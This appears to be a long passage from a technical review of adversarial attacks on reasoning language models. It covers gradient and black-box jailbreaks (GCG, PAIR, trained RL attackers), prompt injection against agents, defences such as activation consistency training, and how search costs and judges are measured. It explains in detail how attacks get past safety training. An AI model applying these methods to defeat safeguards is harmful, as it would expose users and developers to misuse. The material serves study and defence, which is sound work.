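Longer thinking helped little with attacked images in the OpenAI experiments. A version of o1 that accepts images misclassified 46% of a set of attacked pictures, and still misclassified 39% at the longest thinking time. In *Get Rich or Die Scaling*, McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) suggest that reasoning can't correct for an attack that has already corrupted the model's perception of the input. Their Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH) predicts that extra computation at answer time helps more when the components of the attacked input resemble the model's training data. Adversarial training, which means training on attacked examples, is one way to increase that resemblance.

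They compared three similar models that read images and text. LLaVA-v1.5 had no adversarial training, FARE-LLaVA had a little, and Delta2-LLaVA had a lot. The attacker had white-box access and used projected gradient descent, which adjusts all the pixels along the gradient while keeping each one within a fixed distance of its original value. Pixel values are nearly continuous, so, as with the soft-token attack, this search is much easier than choosing tokens for a suffix.

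In one experiment, the prompt asked about an object's shape, colour or texture, and the attacker tried to force a wrong answer. The researchers added a sentence describing the object correctly, with an instruction to trust the text over the image, and repeated the sentence up to five times. The table shows the average number of steps the attacker needed when each pixel could change by up to a quarter of its range.

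| Model | No added text | Sentence once | Sentence five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained the most, as RICH predicts. When the researchers cut the permitted change to a quarter of that size, FARE-LLaVA also gained more (from 18.8 steps to 27.2), and the attack never broke Delta2-LLaVA within 100 steps.

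However, these models don't write reasoning traces, and the "extra computation" is a longer prompt. Most of Delta2-LLaVA's gain came from adding the sentence once, and the further rise from 50.8 to 63.2 could be noise, given standard errors of 9.8 and 8.4. The experiment is good evidence that a robust model makes better use of a helpful instruction, but weak evidence about the effect of longer thinking.

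McDonald and colleagues came closer to testing reasoning when they asked models to describe the attacked pictures that had fooled o1 before classifying them. This raised accuracy from 38.0% to 44.5% for LLaVA-v1.5, from 56.0% to 65.5% for FARE-LLaVA and from 62.0% to 73.0% for Delta2-LLaVA. Only the last two gains were statistically significant at the researchers' threshold. With 200 pictures, though, the difference between LLaVA-v1.5's gain of 6.5 points and Delta2-LLaVA's gain of 11 could easily be due to chance.

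The most relevant test used InternVL 3.5 gpt-oss 20B, a reasoning model that accepts images. It forced the model to reason for a set number of tokens, up to thousands per picture, and averaged the results over 30 runs. More reasoning did little to improve the original model's accuracy on attacked pictures, but improved it significantly after light adversarial training of the part that processes images.

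Some versions of the training made the model more accurate on attacked pictures from the start, and those versions gained less from longer reasoning. This complicates the rich-get-richer hypothesis. The researchers suggest that training had already captured most of the available improvement. A model needs enough robustness to understand the input, but beyond some point longer reasoning may add less.

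RICH also has to explain why longer thinking helped against the soft tokens, which were a strong gradient attack on models with no adversarial training against them. One likely reason is that the attacker controlled only the text between the tags and left the mathematics problem readable, whereas an attacked image is itself what the model has to interpret. An adversarial suffix is more like the soft tokens, because it leaves the request next to it intact. McDonald and colleagues tested only attacks on images, so how far the hypothesis applies to suffixes remains open.

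### Newer models

Tests on newer models have mostly used attacks written in ordinary language, and the effect of longer thinking varies widely between models. *Safety Paradox* (Hoang, Le and colleagues, 2026) applied one fixed jailbreak to 520 harmful requests. The jailbreak exploits a model's ability to recognise harmful text. The table compares the attack success rate at the lowest and highest reasoning settings reported for each model.

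| Model | Lowest setting | Highest setting | Reasoning tokens at the highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.7% (none) | 0.2% | 3,843 |
| GPT-5 | 33.7% (low) | About 51.5% | 3,825 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 98.8% (none) | 76.3% | Over 1,600 |
| Qwen 3.6 35B | 43.5% (none) | 95.2% | Over 2,400 |

They also report a 99.0% rate for GPT-5 without reasoning, but that equals their figure for GPT-5 Chat, so the comparison may involve two different models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed between 93.7% and 96.2% at every setting, but it wrote only about 120 reasoning tokens each time, so this barely tested the effect of longer thinking.

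Hoang and colleagues credit the gpt-oss result to deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to recall its safety rules and check a request against them. The traces they examined contained rules that were not in the prompt. Qwen's extra reasoning more than doubled the attack's success rate, which suggests that the amount of reasoning matters less than how the model is trained to use it.

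Even deliberative alignment worked only against some attacks. In *Strong but Brittle*, Chen and colleagues found that two of their attacks on gpt-oss succeeded more than 85% of the time at low, medium and high reasoning effort. Unlike the jailbreak in *Safety Paradox*, these attacks were designed to exploit the reasoning itself, so reasoning for longer did not help the model once they had subverted that process.

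Two studies from late 2025 also differ on whether more reasoning makes a model more robust. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) compared a model with and without its extended reasoning mode under attacks spread over several turns of conversation, and found that reasoning made it substantially more robust. In *Chain-of-Thought Hijacking* (2025), an attack on GPT-5-mini succeeded more often at low reasoning effort than at minimal or high effort. That test used only 50 requests, but the pattern resembles the early rise in attack success that the OpenAI researchers saw with some of their many-shot attacks.

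The best recent evidence on adaptive attackers comes from work on prompt injection. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write injections against a series of increasingly robust targets, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Terra. They then tested it on 560 cases at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Success on a single attempt | Success within ten attempts |
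|---|---|---|
| Low | 19.4% | 48.4% |
| Medium | 18.3% | 45.0% |
| High | 17.6% | 43.6% |

More reasoning effort lowered the attack's success rate only slightly, from 48.4% to 43.6%, or 27 fewer successes in 560 cases. The quality of the attack mattered far more, since attackers trained with two earlier methods never succeeded against the same model at medium effort. Yin and colleagues didn't retrain their attacker for each effort level, so an attacker trained against high effort might remove the small advantage.

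Reasoning may even make prompt injection slightly easier against some recent Claude models. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a benchmark that allowed 100 attempts, and attackers succeeded in 21.7% of cases with extended thinking and 14.8% without it, the reverse of the usual pattern in earlier Claude models. For the later Opus 4.8, VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that attacks on a browser agent succeeded 0.5% of the time with thinking and safeguards on. The rate was zero with thinking off, but the difference is too small to be strong evidence about the effect of thinking.

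White-box evidence on newer reasoning models is scarcer. *Adaptive Probe-based Steering for Robust LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack that edits a model's activations instead of searching for a suffix. Under this attack, two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B-Thinking and GLM-4.6V-Flash, gave extremely harmful final answers and did worse than all 12 defences in the paper's main tests. The experiment did not vary thinking time, and an attacker who can edit activations has more power than one who can only add tokens. None of these newer experiments optimised an input through a complete trace to a chosen answer, so evidence on that attack still comes mainly from mathematics problems and two OpenAI models from 2024.

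## Attacks scored only on the final answer

An attacker can target the final answer without calculating its probability. A program submits a prompt, the model reasons at any length before answering, and a judge scores the answer. The program then revises the prompt and tries again. This method needs no gradient, target string or access to the reasoning trace, so it also works on models whose developers hide the trace.

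### A sample instead of a sum

The probability of a given answer is a sum over every trace the model might write. Each time the model responds, it picks one trace and one answer with exactly the probabilities in that sum. With R(y) as the judge's score for an answer, the average over n responses,

(1/n) Σ R(yᵢ)

is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected harm, however long the traces are. In the drinks example, an attacker who asked 100 times would get "Tea" about 13 or 14 times without ever learning that three traces exist. The estimate uses no stored traces that could go out of date, and it counts every wording of a harmful answer.

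The drawback is that each response carries little information. If one prompt succeeds 5% of the time and another 10%, a yes-or-no score needs about 220 responses to each before the difference reaches two standard errors. The problem is worse when successes are rare. If a change to the prompt raises the probability of a harmful answer from one in a million to one in 100,000, a log-probability loss falls from 13.8 to 11.5, so the search can detect the improvement. An attacker who sees only answers would almost certainly see only refusals before and after the change.

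The judge's mistakes also affect the search. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, independently each time, a search that makes 90 attempts has a 60% chance of at least one false success. If the search stops at the first reported success, a false one would leave it with a useless prompt.

### PAIR against TARS

The best-known attack of this type is PAIR (Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement), which Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*. One language model, the attacker, writes a prompt in ordinary language. The target answers, a judge scores the answer, and the attacker uses both the answer and the score to write its next prompt. The standard version runs 30 conversations in parallel for up to three rounds each, for a maximum of 90 queries.

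PAIR gains less from revising its prompts than one might expect. Chao and colleagues found that most successes came on the first or second attempt in a conversation, and that very long conversations did worse because the attacker began to repeat itself. The method seems to get much of its strength from trying many different openings.

They also tested the judges' accuracy on 100 responses labelled by three experts. GPT-4 wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless responses and missed 7% of the jailbreaks. Llama Guard, an open classifier, wrongly flagged only 7% but missed 47%. They chose Llama Guard because they considered false alarms the worse error. That is reasonable for a published success rate, but it means the search sometimes continues after it has found a jailbreak.

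Kim and colleagues ran PAIR on their reasoning models and passed only the final answer to the attacker and the judge. They point out that this optimises the answer directly and indirectly favours prompts that elicit reasoning ending in a harmful answer. PAIR also rarely disrupted the output format. The end-of-thinking marker appeared in 99.89% of the TARS model's outputs and 94.79% of the supervised model's, whereas under GCG nearly a third of the TARS model's outputs lacked it.

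Among outputs with the marker, the defence success rate was 94.45% for TARS and 72.97% for the supervised model. Kim and colleagues don't give PAIR results for outputs without the marker, but these are few enough that the overall attack success rate must fall within a narrow range.

| Attack | Success against TARS | Success against the supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| GCG, aimed at the start of the trace | 10.0% | 17.6% |
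| PAIR, scored on the answer | 5.5% to 5.7% | 25.6% to 30.8% |

TARS came first under both attacks, but its lead was much larger under PAIR, where the supervised model fell behind the model without reasoning.

The PAIR ranking is probably the better guide to how the training methods compare, because for every model PAIR optimised the text that the graders scored. The supervised model's lead under GCG over the model without reasoning may have come more from the target position than from anything it had learned about safety.

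The TARS figure may still overstate the model's absolute safety, because some of its training prompts resembled PAIR's attacks. Part of its reinforcement learning used prompts from an automated red-teaming tool, in styles that included role play, hypotheticals and manipulation through authority. PAIR's attacker uses role play, logical appeal and endorsement by authority. The comparison models trained on the same prompts, so this similarity doesn't explain the gap between them and TARS.

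Kim and colleagues also used a modest attacker, a 7-billion-parameter model altered so that it doesn't refuse, and the same model acted as the judge during the search. If that judge accepted weak answers, the search would have stopped early, and HarmBench's classifier would then have counted the attempt as a successful defence.

### Guiding the search with another model's loss

Sabbaghi, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Reasoning at Jailbreaking Time*, argue that a yes-or-no verdict is too sparse to guide a search against a well-defended model. They return to GCG's loss but don't use its gradient. An attacker model writes 16 prompts in ordinary language, and the program ranks them by how likely each makes the target model to open with the usual compliant phrase. A second model compares the prompts and explains why some scored better. A third uses the explanation to rewrite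 the attacker's instructions. The program keeps the most promising instructions and returns to earlier ones when a line of revision stops helping.

The loss did help. When Sabbaghi and colleagues ran PAIR for 15 rounds against Llama 2 7B, only 11% of its successes came after the third round, compared with 37% for their own method. Against a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, their method succeeded on 44% of requests, PAIR on 22% and GCG on 2%. The successful answers from that model didn't begin with the target phrase, and the loss stayed high throughout. But prompts with a lower loss were still more likely to work, so the phrase was useful for ranking prompts.

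The method needs the target's token probabilities, which OpenAI did not provide for o1-preview. Sabbaghi and colleagues therefore calculated the loss on three open models that were not reasoning models. They sent every prompt from the search to o1-preview, up to 240 for each request, judged only o1-preview's answers, and checked the successes by hand.

| Attack on o1-preview | Success on 50 requests |
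|---|---|
| PAIR | 16% |
| TAP-T, a tree-search relative of PAIR | 20% |
| Best single prompt from one open model | 10% to 14% |
| All prompts, loss from one open model | 6% to 30% |
| All prompts, loss averaged over three open models | 56% |

The search optimised the old proxy on models that don't produce a reasoning trace, so no part of it modelled o1-preview's reasoning. It relied on many attempts to find prompts that still worked when the model reasoned first. The number of attempts clearly mattered, since sending only the best prompt worked about as well as PAIR or slightly worse. The 56% comes from 28 of 50 requests, with a standard error of seven percentage points, so the lead over PAIR is real but its size is uncertain.

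The result dates from February 2025 and concerns a 2024 model, so it is not evidence of how current models would do. The same method succeeded on all the requests against DeepSeek's then newly released model, but Sabbaghi and colleagues ran no other attack on it for comparison. The more lasting finding is that a better search can achieve more than three times PAIR's low success rate on a model that reasons before it answers.

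### Training the attacker

PAIR's attacker starts afresh with every request. Reinforcement learning instead changes the attacker model itself, so that it carries what worked on one request over to the next. The usual algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the attacker write a group of K prompts for the same request and gives each one an advantage,

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

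Training then makes prompts with a positive advantage more likely. The gradient passes only through the attacker, so the target can reason for thousands of tokens before giving its final answer.

If every prompt in the group fails, every advantage is zero and the attacker learns nothing. Yin and colleagues write the chance that a group is informative, with s as the chance that a single prompt succeeds, as

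1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

A group of 16 prompts has an 81% chance of containing at least one success when one prompt in ten succeeds, but only a 1.6% chance when one in a thousand does. The researchers call this lack of successes a cold start, and it is why they trained their attacker against a series of increasingly robust models.

The attacker's success depended heavily on the choice of intermediate models. An attacker trained on GPT-4o-mini before GPT-5.6-Luna succeeded on 1.4% of cases within ten attempts, compared with 87.5% for one trained on GPT-5-nano first. The final attacker, trained last against GPT-5.6-Terra, also worked on six models it had not been trained against, including GPT-6-Luna (47.3%). Another of the six was a Qwen model with SecOPD, a defence designed to resist adaptive prompt injection. The trained attacker succeeded against it in 87.1% of cases, while the untrained attacker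 succeeded in none.

Other researchers have tried to make better use of scarce rewards. In *Learning to Inject* (2026), the reward depends on whether the attack succeeds, whether the model also completes the user's task, and how the attempt compares with the best earlier one, so rewards can differ within a group even when every attack fails. *PISmith* (2026) argues that training against a weak and a strong target at the same time takes more resources without solving the underlying problem. But PISmith's algorithm also scored zero when Yin and colleagues applied it directly to the GPT-5.6 models.

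In *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models*, Lin, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answer alone is a good enough signal for jailbreaks. They noticed that successful attacks on Qwen3-8B tended to draw less attention to harmful words in the prompt and more to those in the reasoning trace. They built a reward from this pattern, which requires white-box access during training, and compared it with two rewards based on success.

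| Reward | Attack success rate | Average turns to succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Success or failure | 82% | 3.10 |
| GPT-4's harm score, 0 to 10 | 88% | 2.45 |
| Attention to the prompt and the trace | 96% | 1.71 |

Access to the model's internals made the attack more effective, but an attacker who saw only success or failure still achieved most of the same results. The gap would probably be wider on a model that resists better, because a reward based on success would usually be zero.

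Developers use the same technique. OpenAI trains an attacker called GPT-Red together with a set of defending models, and rewards the attacker for each valid failure it causes. It uses GPT-Red in training its products. The company reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one-sixth as often as its best model from four months earlier on its hardest test of direct prompt injection.

### Activation consistency training

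*Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) uses trained attackers to compare two defences. Both defences start from pairs of prompts, each made up of a plain harmful request and a jailbreak that disguises the same request. The aim is for the model to treat the jailbreak like the plain request.

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) does this through the output. The original model answers the plain request, and the new model learns to write the same trace and answer when it sees the disguised one. Activation consistency training (ACT) works on the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes for each token at each layer. With p for the plain request, p′ for the disguised one, θ₀ for the original model and θ for the model in training, the loss for one pair is

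L(θ) = Σ_ℓ Σ_t ‖ h_θ(p′)[ℓ, t] − h_θ₀(p)[ℓ, t] ‖²

Here h is the activation vector at layer ℓ and token t. The sum covers every layer, but only the tokens that both prompts share at their ends. These are typically about six template tokens that close the user's message, open the model's turn and begin the reasoning trace. If the activation at one of these tokens were (2, −1) for the plain request and (0, 1) for the disguised one, that difference would add 4 + 4 = 8 to the loss. A second term applies the same loss to harmless prompts to keep the model's behaviour on them unchanged.

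ACT therefore never trains on a trace. It tries to put the model in the state it would have been in, just before reasoning begins, if the user had asked openly. The resulting model can only be as safe as the original model's response to the open request, because ACT copies that state whether or not it leads to a refusal.

### Five models and an attacker for each

Shah and colleagues trained both defences on five reasoning models, with about 100 jailbreak pairs and 100 harmless prompts for each. They then trained a separate 7-billion-parameter attacker from scratch against every version of every model. The attacker's input included its earlier attempts, the target's responses and their scores, and its reward was the highest score it reached in five rounds. Training used 15 harmful requests and about 1,800 attempts. In the final test, the attacker had 40 attempts at each request, and the attack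 counted as successful if any of them worked.

The table gives attack success rates, first for fixed jailbreak prompts and then for the trained attacker.

| Model | Undefended | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12.2% → 94% | 0.0% → 1% | 4.5% → 1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% → 100% | 18.4% → 30% | 0.0% → 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 63.2% → 100% | 51.0% → 36% | 2.4% → 14% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 73.5% → 88% | 14.3% → 57% | 11.2% → 33% |
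| Phi-4-reasoning | 30.0% → 97% | 0.0% → 15.3% | 1.0% → 0% |

The trained attackers succeeded on nearly every request against the undefended models. ACT cut the attackers' success rate to 1% or less on three models, and did better than BCT on every model except GPT-OSS-20B, where the two tied. Fixed prompts had made the undefended GPT-OSS-20B look fairly safe, which shows why the adaptive test matters.

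But the attackers could have been stronger. Against Qwen3-1.7B with BCT, the trained attacker had 40 attempts per request and still did worse than single fixed prompts (36% against 51.0%). It would have done better if it had also tried the fixed prompts.

The near-zero results could also be partly due to a cold start, because each attacker began with no experience of beating a defended model. If ACT made the target refuse everything at first, nearly all the scores would have been close to zero and the attacker would have had little to learn from. This problem is less severe than in the prompt-injection experiments, because the attackers had example jailbreaks and a graded score. A fairer test would continue training an attacker that had already beaten the undefended model or the BCT version, much as Yin and colleagues did. SecOPD also looked secure against an attacker without that preparation.

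ACT also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, by 2.7 to 7.9 points, compared with 0.4 to 2.4 for BCT. MMLU doesn't test whether a model has started refusing harmless questions that sound dangerous, the side effect one would expect from this kind of training.

### When the ranking reverses

Shah and colleagues also trained ACT and BCT as defences against prompt injection. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT looked far better against fixed attacks, which on one benchmark, Open-Prompt-Injection, succeeded 4.4% of the time against BCT and 29.6% against ACT. But trained attackers succeeded more often against BCT (57.4%) than against ACT (37.0%).

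Those two pairs of numbers come from different benchmarks. The adaptive test used AlpacaFarm, a set of ordinary instructions. AlpacaFarm also has fixed attacks, so adaptive and fixed attacks can be compared on the same benchmark.

| GPT-OSS-20B, prompt injection | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|
| Open-Prompt-Injection, fixed attacks | 4.4% | 29.6% |
| AlpacaFarm, fixed attacks | 27.6% | 39.3% |
| AlpacaFarm, trained attacker, best of eight | 57.4% | 37.0% |

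The reversal still holds, although BCT's original lead was smaller than it appears in the first row. The trained attacker roughly doubled the success rate against BCT, but against ACT it did no better than the fixed attacks, even with eight attempts per case. ACT may leave less for an attacker to discover, or the attacker may never have learned to use weaknesses that the fixed attacks had already found, in which case 37.0% is too low.

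A developer might still prefer BCT on this model. With BCT, the model ignored the injection and completed the user's task in at least one of eight attempts in 68.5% of cases in the adaptive test, compared with 39.8% with ACT.

Prompt injection was much harder to stop than jailbreaks. On Qwen3-8B, ACT reduced the success rate of AlpacaFarm's fixed attacks to 0.7%, but a trained attacker still succeeded in 59.3% of cases. On Gemma, a trained attacker succeeded in at least 96% of cases with either defence. These attackers had about 19,200 training attempts, more than ten times as many as the jailbreak attackers. They also had an easier goal, to make the response begin with a particular word. These advantages may explain as much of the difference between the prompt injection and jailbreak results as the defences do.

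### Refusing after compliant reasoning

Shah and colleagues then tested whether the defences depend on the trace. They took jailbreak prompts that had worked on the undefended model and kept the traces in which that model reasoned towards complying. They inserted each trace into the defended model's output as though the defended model had written it, and had that model generate only the final answer.

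The ACT versions of all five models refused at least 98% of the time, while most of the BCT versions followed the supplied reasoning. On Qwen3-8B, Shah and colleagues also left the trace open so that the ACT model could add to it. The model continued the compliant reasoning for an average of 342 tokens, then refused in 95% of cases. When they supplied the compliant trace and the first sentence of a compliant answer, it refused all 82 requests.

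This is the clearest evidence so far that controlling the trace doesn't always control the answer. ACT's protection probably survives a supplied trace because every later token can still attend to the template tokens where ACT made its change. BCT taught safe answers together with safe reasoning, so less of its protection remained when the reasoning changed.

Shah and colleagues counted refusals with a simple heuristic, which can mislabel answers. A more important limit of their test is that the undefended model wrote the traces, and nobody optimised them against ACT. The prompts were also ones that ACT already resisted. An adversarial suffix could change the activations at the template tokens as well as the trace that follows.

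### Was there a gradient attack?

Shah and colleagues did not try a gradient-based attack, and they list white-box attacks with access to gradients among those that might get past their defences. The near-zero attack success rates they report are therefore not direct evidence of how GCG would perform against those defences, whichever part of the output it targets.

Their analysis suggests what such an attack might target. They averaged the difference between the ACT model's and the original model's activations at the template tokens to get one direction per layer. On Qwen3-8B, adding enough of this direction to the original model raised its refusal rate on jailbreaks from about 1% to 100%. Subtracting it from the ACT model cut the rate from about 96% to 1.2%. The effect was equally strong on Qwen3-1.7B, but adding the direction also made the original model refuse 56% of harmless prompts.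 The results were partial on the other three models.

If much of the defence lies along one direction at tokens before the trace, a white-box search could measure its progress there in a single pass, without generating a trace or estimating a sum. That would remove the main computational obstacle to attacking a reasoning model. The search might still fail, because choosing suffix tokens gives far less control than editing activations directly, and a suffix that prevents the defence from detecting the request might also prevent the rest of the model from answering it. ACT's robustness to gradient attacks remains unknown until someone runs that search.

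## Measured search costs and comparisons of attack algorithms

By the earlier estimate, a search through a fixed 1,000-token trace would take about 2.3 hours per request on a small model. Reported costs range from minutes to thousands of days, though the highest figure is a projection. The range is wide partly because some researchers count steps, while others count queries, processor hours or arithmetic operations. An attack that beats another on one of these measures can do worse on a different one.

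### Steps, queries, hours and operations

A step is one round of an attack's loop, and it can involve very different amounts of computation. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, gave GCG, PAIR and a set of fixed jailbreak templates ten steps each and estimated the operations that each attack used. For a model with N parameters, a prompt and suffix of L tokens and a response of G tokens, one GCG step takes

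(128 + 3) · 2NL + 2NG operations, plus the cost of the judge

The program tests 128 candidate suffixes, and computing the gradient counts as three more tests. With 7 billion parameters and L = 100, the search takes 183 trillion operations. Generating a 250-token response takes only 3.5 trillion, but counting steps treats the two amounts as equal.

| Attack on Qwen2.5-7B | Success within ten steps | Operations to reach 50% success |
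|---|---|---|
| PAIR | 97% | 38.9 trillion |
| Fixed templates | 94% | 22.8 trillion |
| GCG | 73% | 399.7 trillion |

PAIR had the highest success rate, but the templates reached a 50% success rate with about 40% less computation. For 200 requests, PAIR and the templates took 0.5 to 1 hour of processor time and GCG took 3 to 10 hours, depending on the model. On a model with 0.5 billion parameters, the gap between GCG (20.0 trillion operations) and PAIR (15.5 trillion) was much smaller, because PAIR still had to run a 7-billion-parameter attacker model.

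The GCG figures need some caution, because ten steps is a fiftieth of the usual run and 399.7 trillion operations are enough for only a few steps, each of which changes one token. Many of the successes may have been requests that the model would have answered with almost any odd string attached.

The responses in these tests averaged 180 to 320 tokens, which is shorter than most reasoning traces. By the same formula, a response with a 5,000-token trace takes about 70 trillion operations, while a GCG step that targets the start of the trace still takes 183 trillion to score its candidates. The GCG step then takes less than three times as much computation as a query, down from about fifty times, so black-box attacks lose much of their computational advantage against models that produce long traces.

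In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) prefer to count calls to the target model for black-box attacks, because outsiders can't know how many operations a closed model uses, and providers limit or suspend accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. The paper compares 11 attacks at equal numbers of calls, including Best-of-N, which resends a request with random alterations, and TAP, the tree-search relative of PAIR.

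| Llama 3.1 8B | Within 5 calls | Within 100 calls |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 60.5% | 91.5% |
| Best-of-N | 43.5% | 96.0% |

Either Best-of-N or TAP can look better, depending on how many calls the experimenter allows. After 100 calls on two gpt-oss reasoning models, Best-of-N had success rates of 92.0% and 71.0%, compared with 58.0% and 22.5% for TAP. Best-of-N also needs no attacker model. ReNeLLM used the fewest target calls but made many calls to its attacker model.

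Counting calls also hides differences in token use, because a short refusal and a 5,000-token trace each count as one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) therefore charts success rates alongside the average number of tokens per query. PAIR has a high success rate, but several other attacks do nearly as well with far fewer tokens.

*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* found that, for the same total number of operations, existing attacks got more harmful answers when they used more operations to sample outputs and fewer to optimise the prompt. More optimisation sometimes made a prompt worse. A fixed number of operations seems the fairest basis for comparing white-box suffix searches, but someone testing a closed reasoning model would need to report both calls and tokens.

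### Six hours for one function name

Some of the longest search times come from a test on a reasoning model that was reading code. Such models tend to copy function names from a program into their reasoning traces, and *When LLMs Copy to Think* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) used this tendency to get adversarial tokens into the trace. The attacker publishes code with an optimised string as a function name. When the model copies the name, the string sits directly before the words the attacker wants to influence.

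With i for the user's instruction, c(t) for code containing the name t, p for the trace up to the copied name and y for the target string, the loss is

L(i, p, t) = −log p(y | i, c(t), p, t)

The name appears once in the prompt and once in the trace. An attacker would ideally sum this loss over every possible user instruction and every trace that could precede the copy. Li and colleagues tried simpler versions on the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1, using a 35-line program and one GPU.

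| What the search optimised | Instructions and traces covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The copy in the trace only | One of each | All five targets reached |
| Both copies together | One of each | Three of five reached, about six hours per case |
| Both copies together | One instruction, 25 traces | Not run, estimated at 80 days |
| Both copies together | 25 of each | Not run, estimated at over 8,000 days |

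The five targets were endless repetition, an early end to the whole output, an early end to the reasoning, a refusal of a harmless request, and a false report that the code was vulnerable.

The result in the top row is closer to prefilling than to an attack, because the optimised name is in the trace but not in the code, so the model would have had nothing to copy. It does show that the right string in the trace can control what comes next. When the same string had to work in both the code and the trace, the search could no longer make the model end its output or its reasoning early. Suffixes that suppressed reasoning on the same small model took about eight steps to find, but their end marker only had to appear at the start of the trace rather than partway through it.

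Joint optimisation is slow because each swap requires recomputing the trace. The 80-day estimate looks about right for the method. Zou and colleagues' universal search adds prompts one at a time, so if each prompt takes six hours per stage, 25 stages take (1 + 2 + … + 25) × 6 = 1,950 hours, or about 81 days.

These times are for one program on one processor, but a program can test candidates in parallel. A hundred processors might finish the 80-day search in under a day. The 8,000-day search would need thousands of processors or a better method.

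Universal triggers are possible. Li and colleagues wrote one by hand, without running a search. It sent an 8-billion-parameter distilled model into an endless loop whether the instruction was to find vulnerabilities, summarise the code or repair it.

### Cheaper and better searches

Most of GCG's computation goes into testing candidate swaps. *Optimizing Against Safety Representations* (Cakar, Guan and Kehe, 2026) avoids those tests with a method called Soft-GCG. Each position in the suffix holds a weighted mixture of every token in the vocabulary, and the program uses the gradient to adjust the weights. It gradually sharpens each mixture until it is close to a single token, then keeps the token with the most weight. The sharpening matters because a mixture often stops working when it is replaced with the nearest real token.

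In tests by Cakar and colleagues on Llama-2-7B, a search took about 2.5 minutes, compared with 81 for GCG on the same hardware, a 33-fold speed-up. If a search through a fixed 1,000-token trace sped up by the same factor, the estimated 2.3 hours would fall to about four minutes. That figure is a guess, because they didn't test a reasoning model.

Their results on newer chat models were weaker. The success rate on Gemma 3 models fell from 57.7% at 1 billion parameters to 33.6% at 4 billion and zero at 12 billion. The attack scored 100% on the 270-million-parameter model but made its output incoherent. They ran these searches for only 500 steps and chose not to try longer ones, partly for safety reasons, so the zero could be due to the short searches as much as to the model's resistance.

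*Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) keeps GCG's token swaps but divides the search steps differently. It makes ten separate runs of 30 steps, then continues the four most promising suffixes for 50 more steps each. The total is 500 steps, the same number a normal run uses on a single suffix. The choice of suffixes depends partly on the loss for the hardest half of the training requests, because a suffix can have a good average loss and still fail on the difficult ones. On Llama-2-7B, the success rate rose from 43.7% to 78.7%.

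The search time also fell, from 471 minutes to 195, which is harder to explain. Xiao and colleagues credit the staged search, but 500 steps with the same number of candidates should need about the same computation whether or not the search is staged. A count of operations would have helped explain the difference. In the caption of an appendix table for searches on a second model, they also describe the standard deviations as placeholders, so the spread of those results is unknown.

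The search used only chat models. The suffixes were then transferred to other models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can reason before it answers. Success on that model rose from 44.8% to 56.7%, but the paper doesn't give the model's reasoning setting.

An attacker can also put the adversarial tokens at the front of the request instead of the end. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) tested GCG with both positions on 100 harmful requests and five chat models of about 7 billion parameters, with GPT-4 as the judge. Neither position was consistently better. On Qwen2.5, GCG succeeded on 60% of requests with the tokens at the front and 45% with them at the end, while on Mistral the figures were 71% and 94%.

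Trying each finished string in both positions helped more. For strings optimised at the front, success on Vicuna rose from 83% to 99%. Some transfer attacks gained much more. For example, suffixes optimised on Llama 2 went from 24% to 73% on Vicuna. Part of the gain comes from having two attempts, but the second needs only one query and no further search, so a tester has little reason to leave it out.

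Eddoubi and colleagues tested no reasoning models either. The position of the adversarial string could matter more for reasoning models, because a suffix sits right beside the template tokens that open the trace, while a string at the front of the request does not. Activation consistency training makes its change at those template tokens. Position could also matter less, because thousands of tokens of reasoning separate both positions from the answer.

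### How much the judge changes the result

Cakar and colleagues scored Soft-GCG by phrase-matching, which only looks for stock refusals and can badly overstate an attack's success. In another of their experiments, after 200 steps of ordinary GCG on Llama-2-7B, phrase-matching gave a success rate of 76%, while two safety classifiers gave zero. Even with no suffix, phrase-matching counted 39% of the replies as successes. Soft-GCG is certainly faster than GCG, but the evidence that it produces more harmful answers is much weaker.

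Tan and colleagues measured the same error on two small chat models, using GPT-4o as the stricter judge.

| Model and requests | Phrase-matching | GPT-4o | Overstatement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, general | 93.3% | 62.6% | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B, code | 92.7% | 66.1% | 26.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, general | 68.7% | 39.9% | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, code | 80.6% | 63.4% | 17.2 |

Phrase-matching overstates success by amounts that vary too much for a fixed correction. It failed on gpt-oss-20b, the only reasoning model in the study, so how much it would overstate success on reasoning models is still unknown.

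A weak judge can also make a new algorithm look better than it is. Tan and colleagues tried a variant called T-GCG, which sometimes accepts a slightly worse suffix so that the search doesn't get stuck. On the Llama model, it raised the phrase-matching score from 68.7% to 73.6%, while the score with GPT-4o as the judge fell from 39.9% to 37.8%. Both changes are within the variation between runs.

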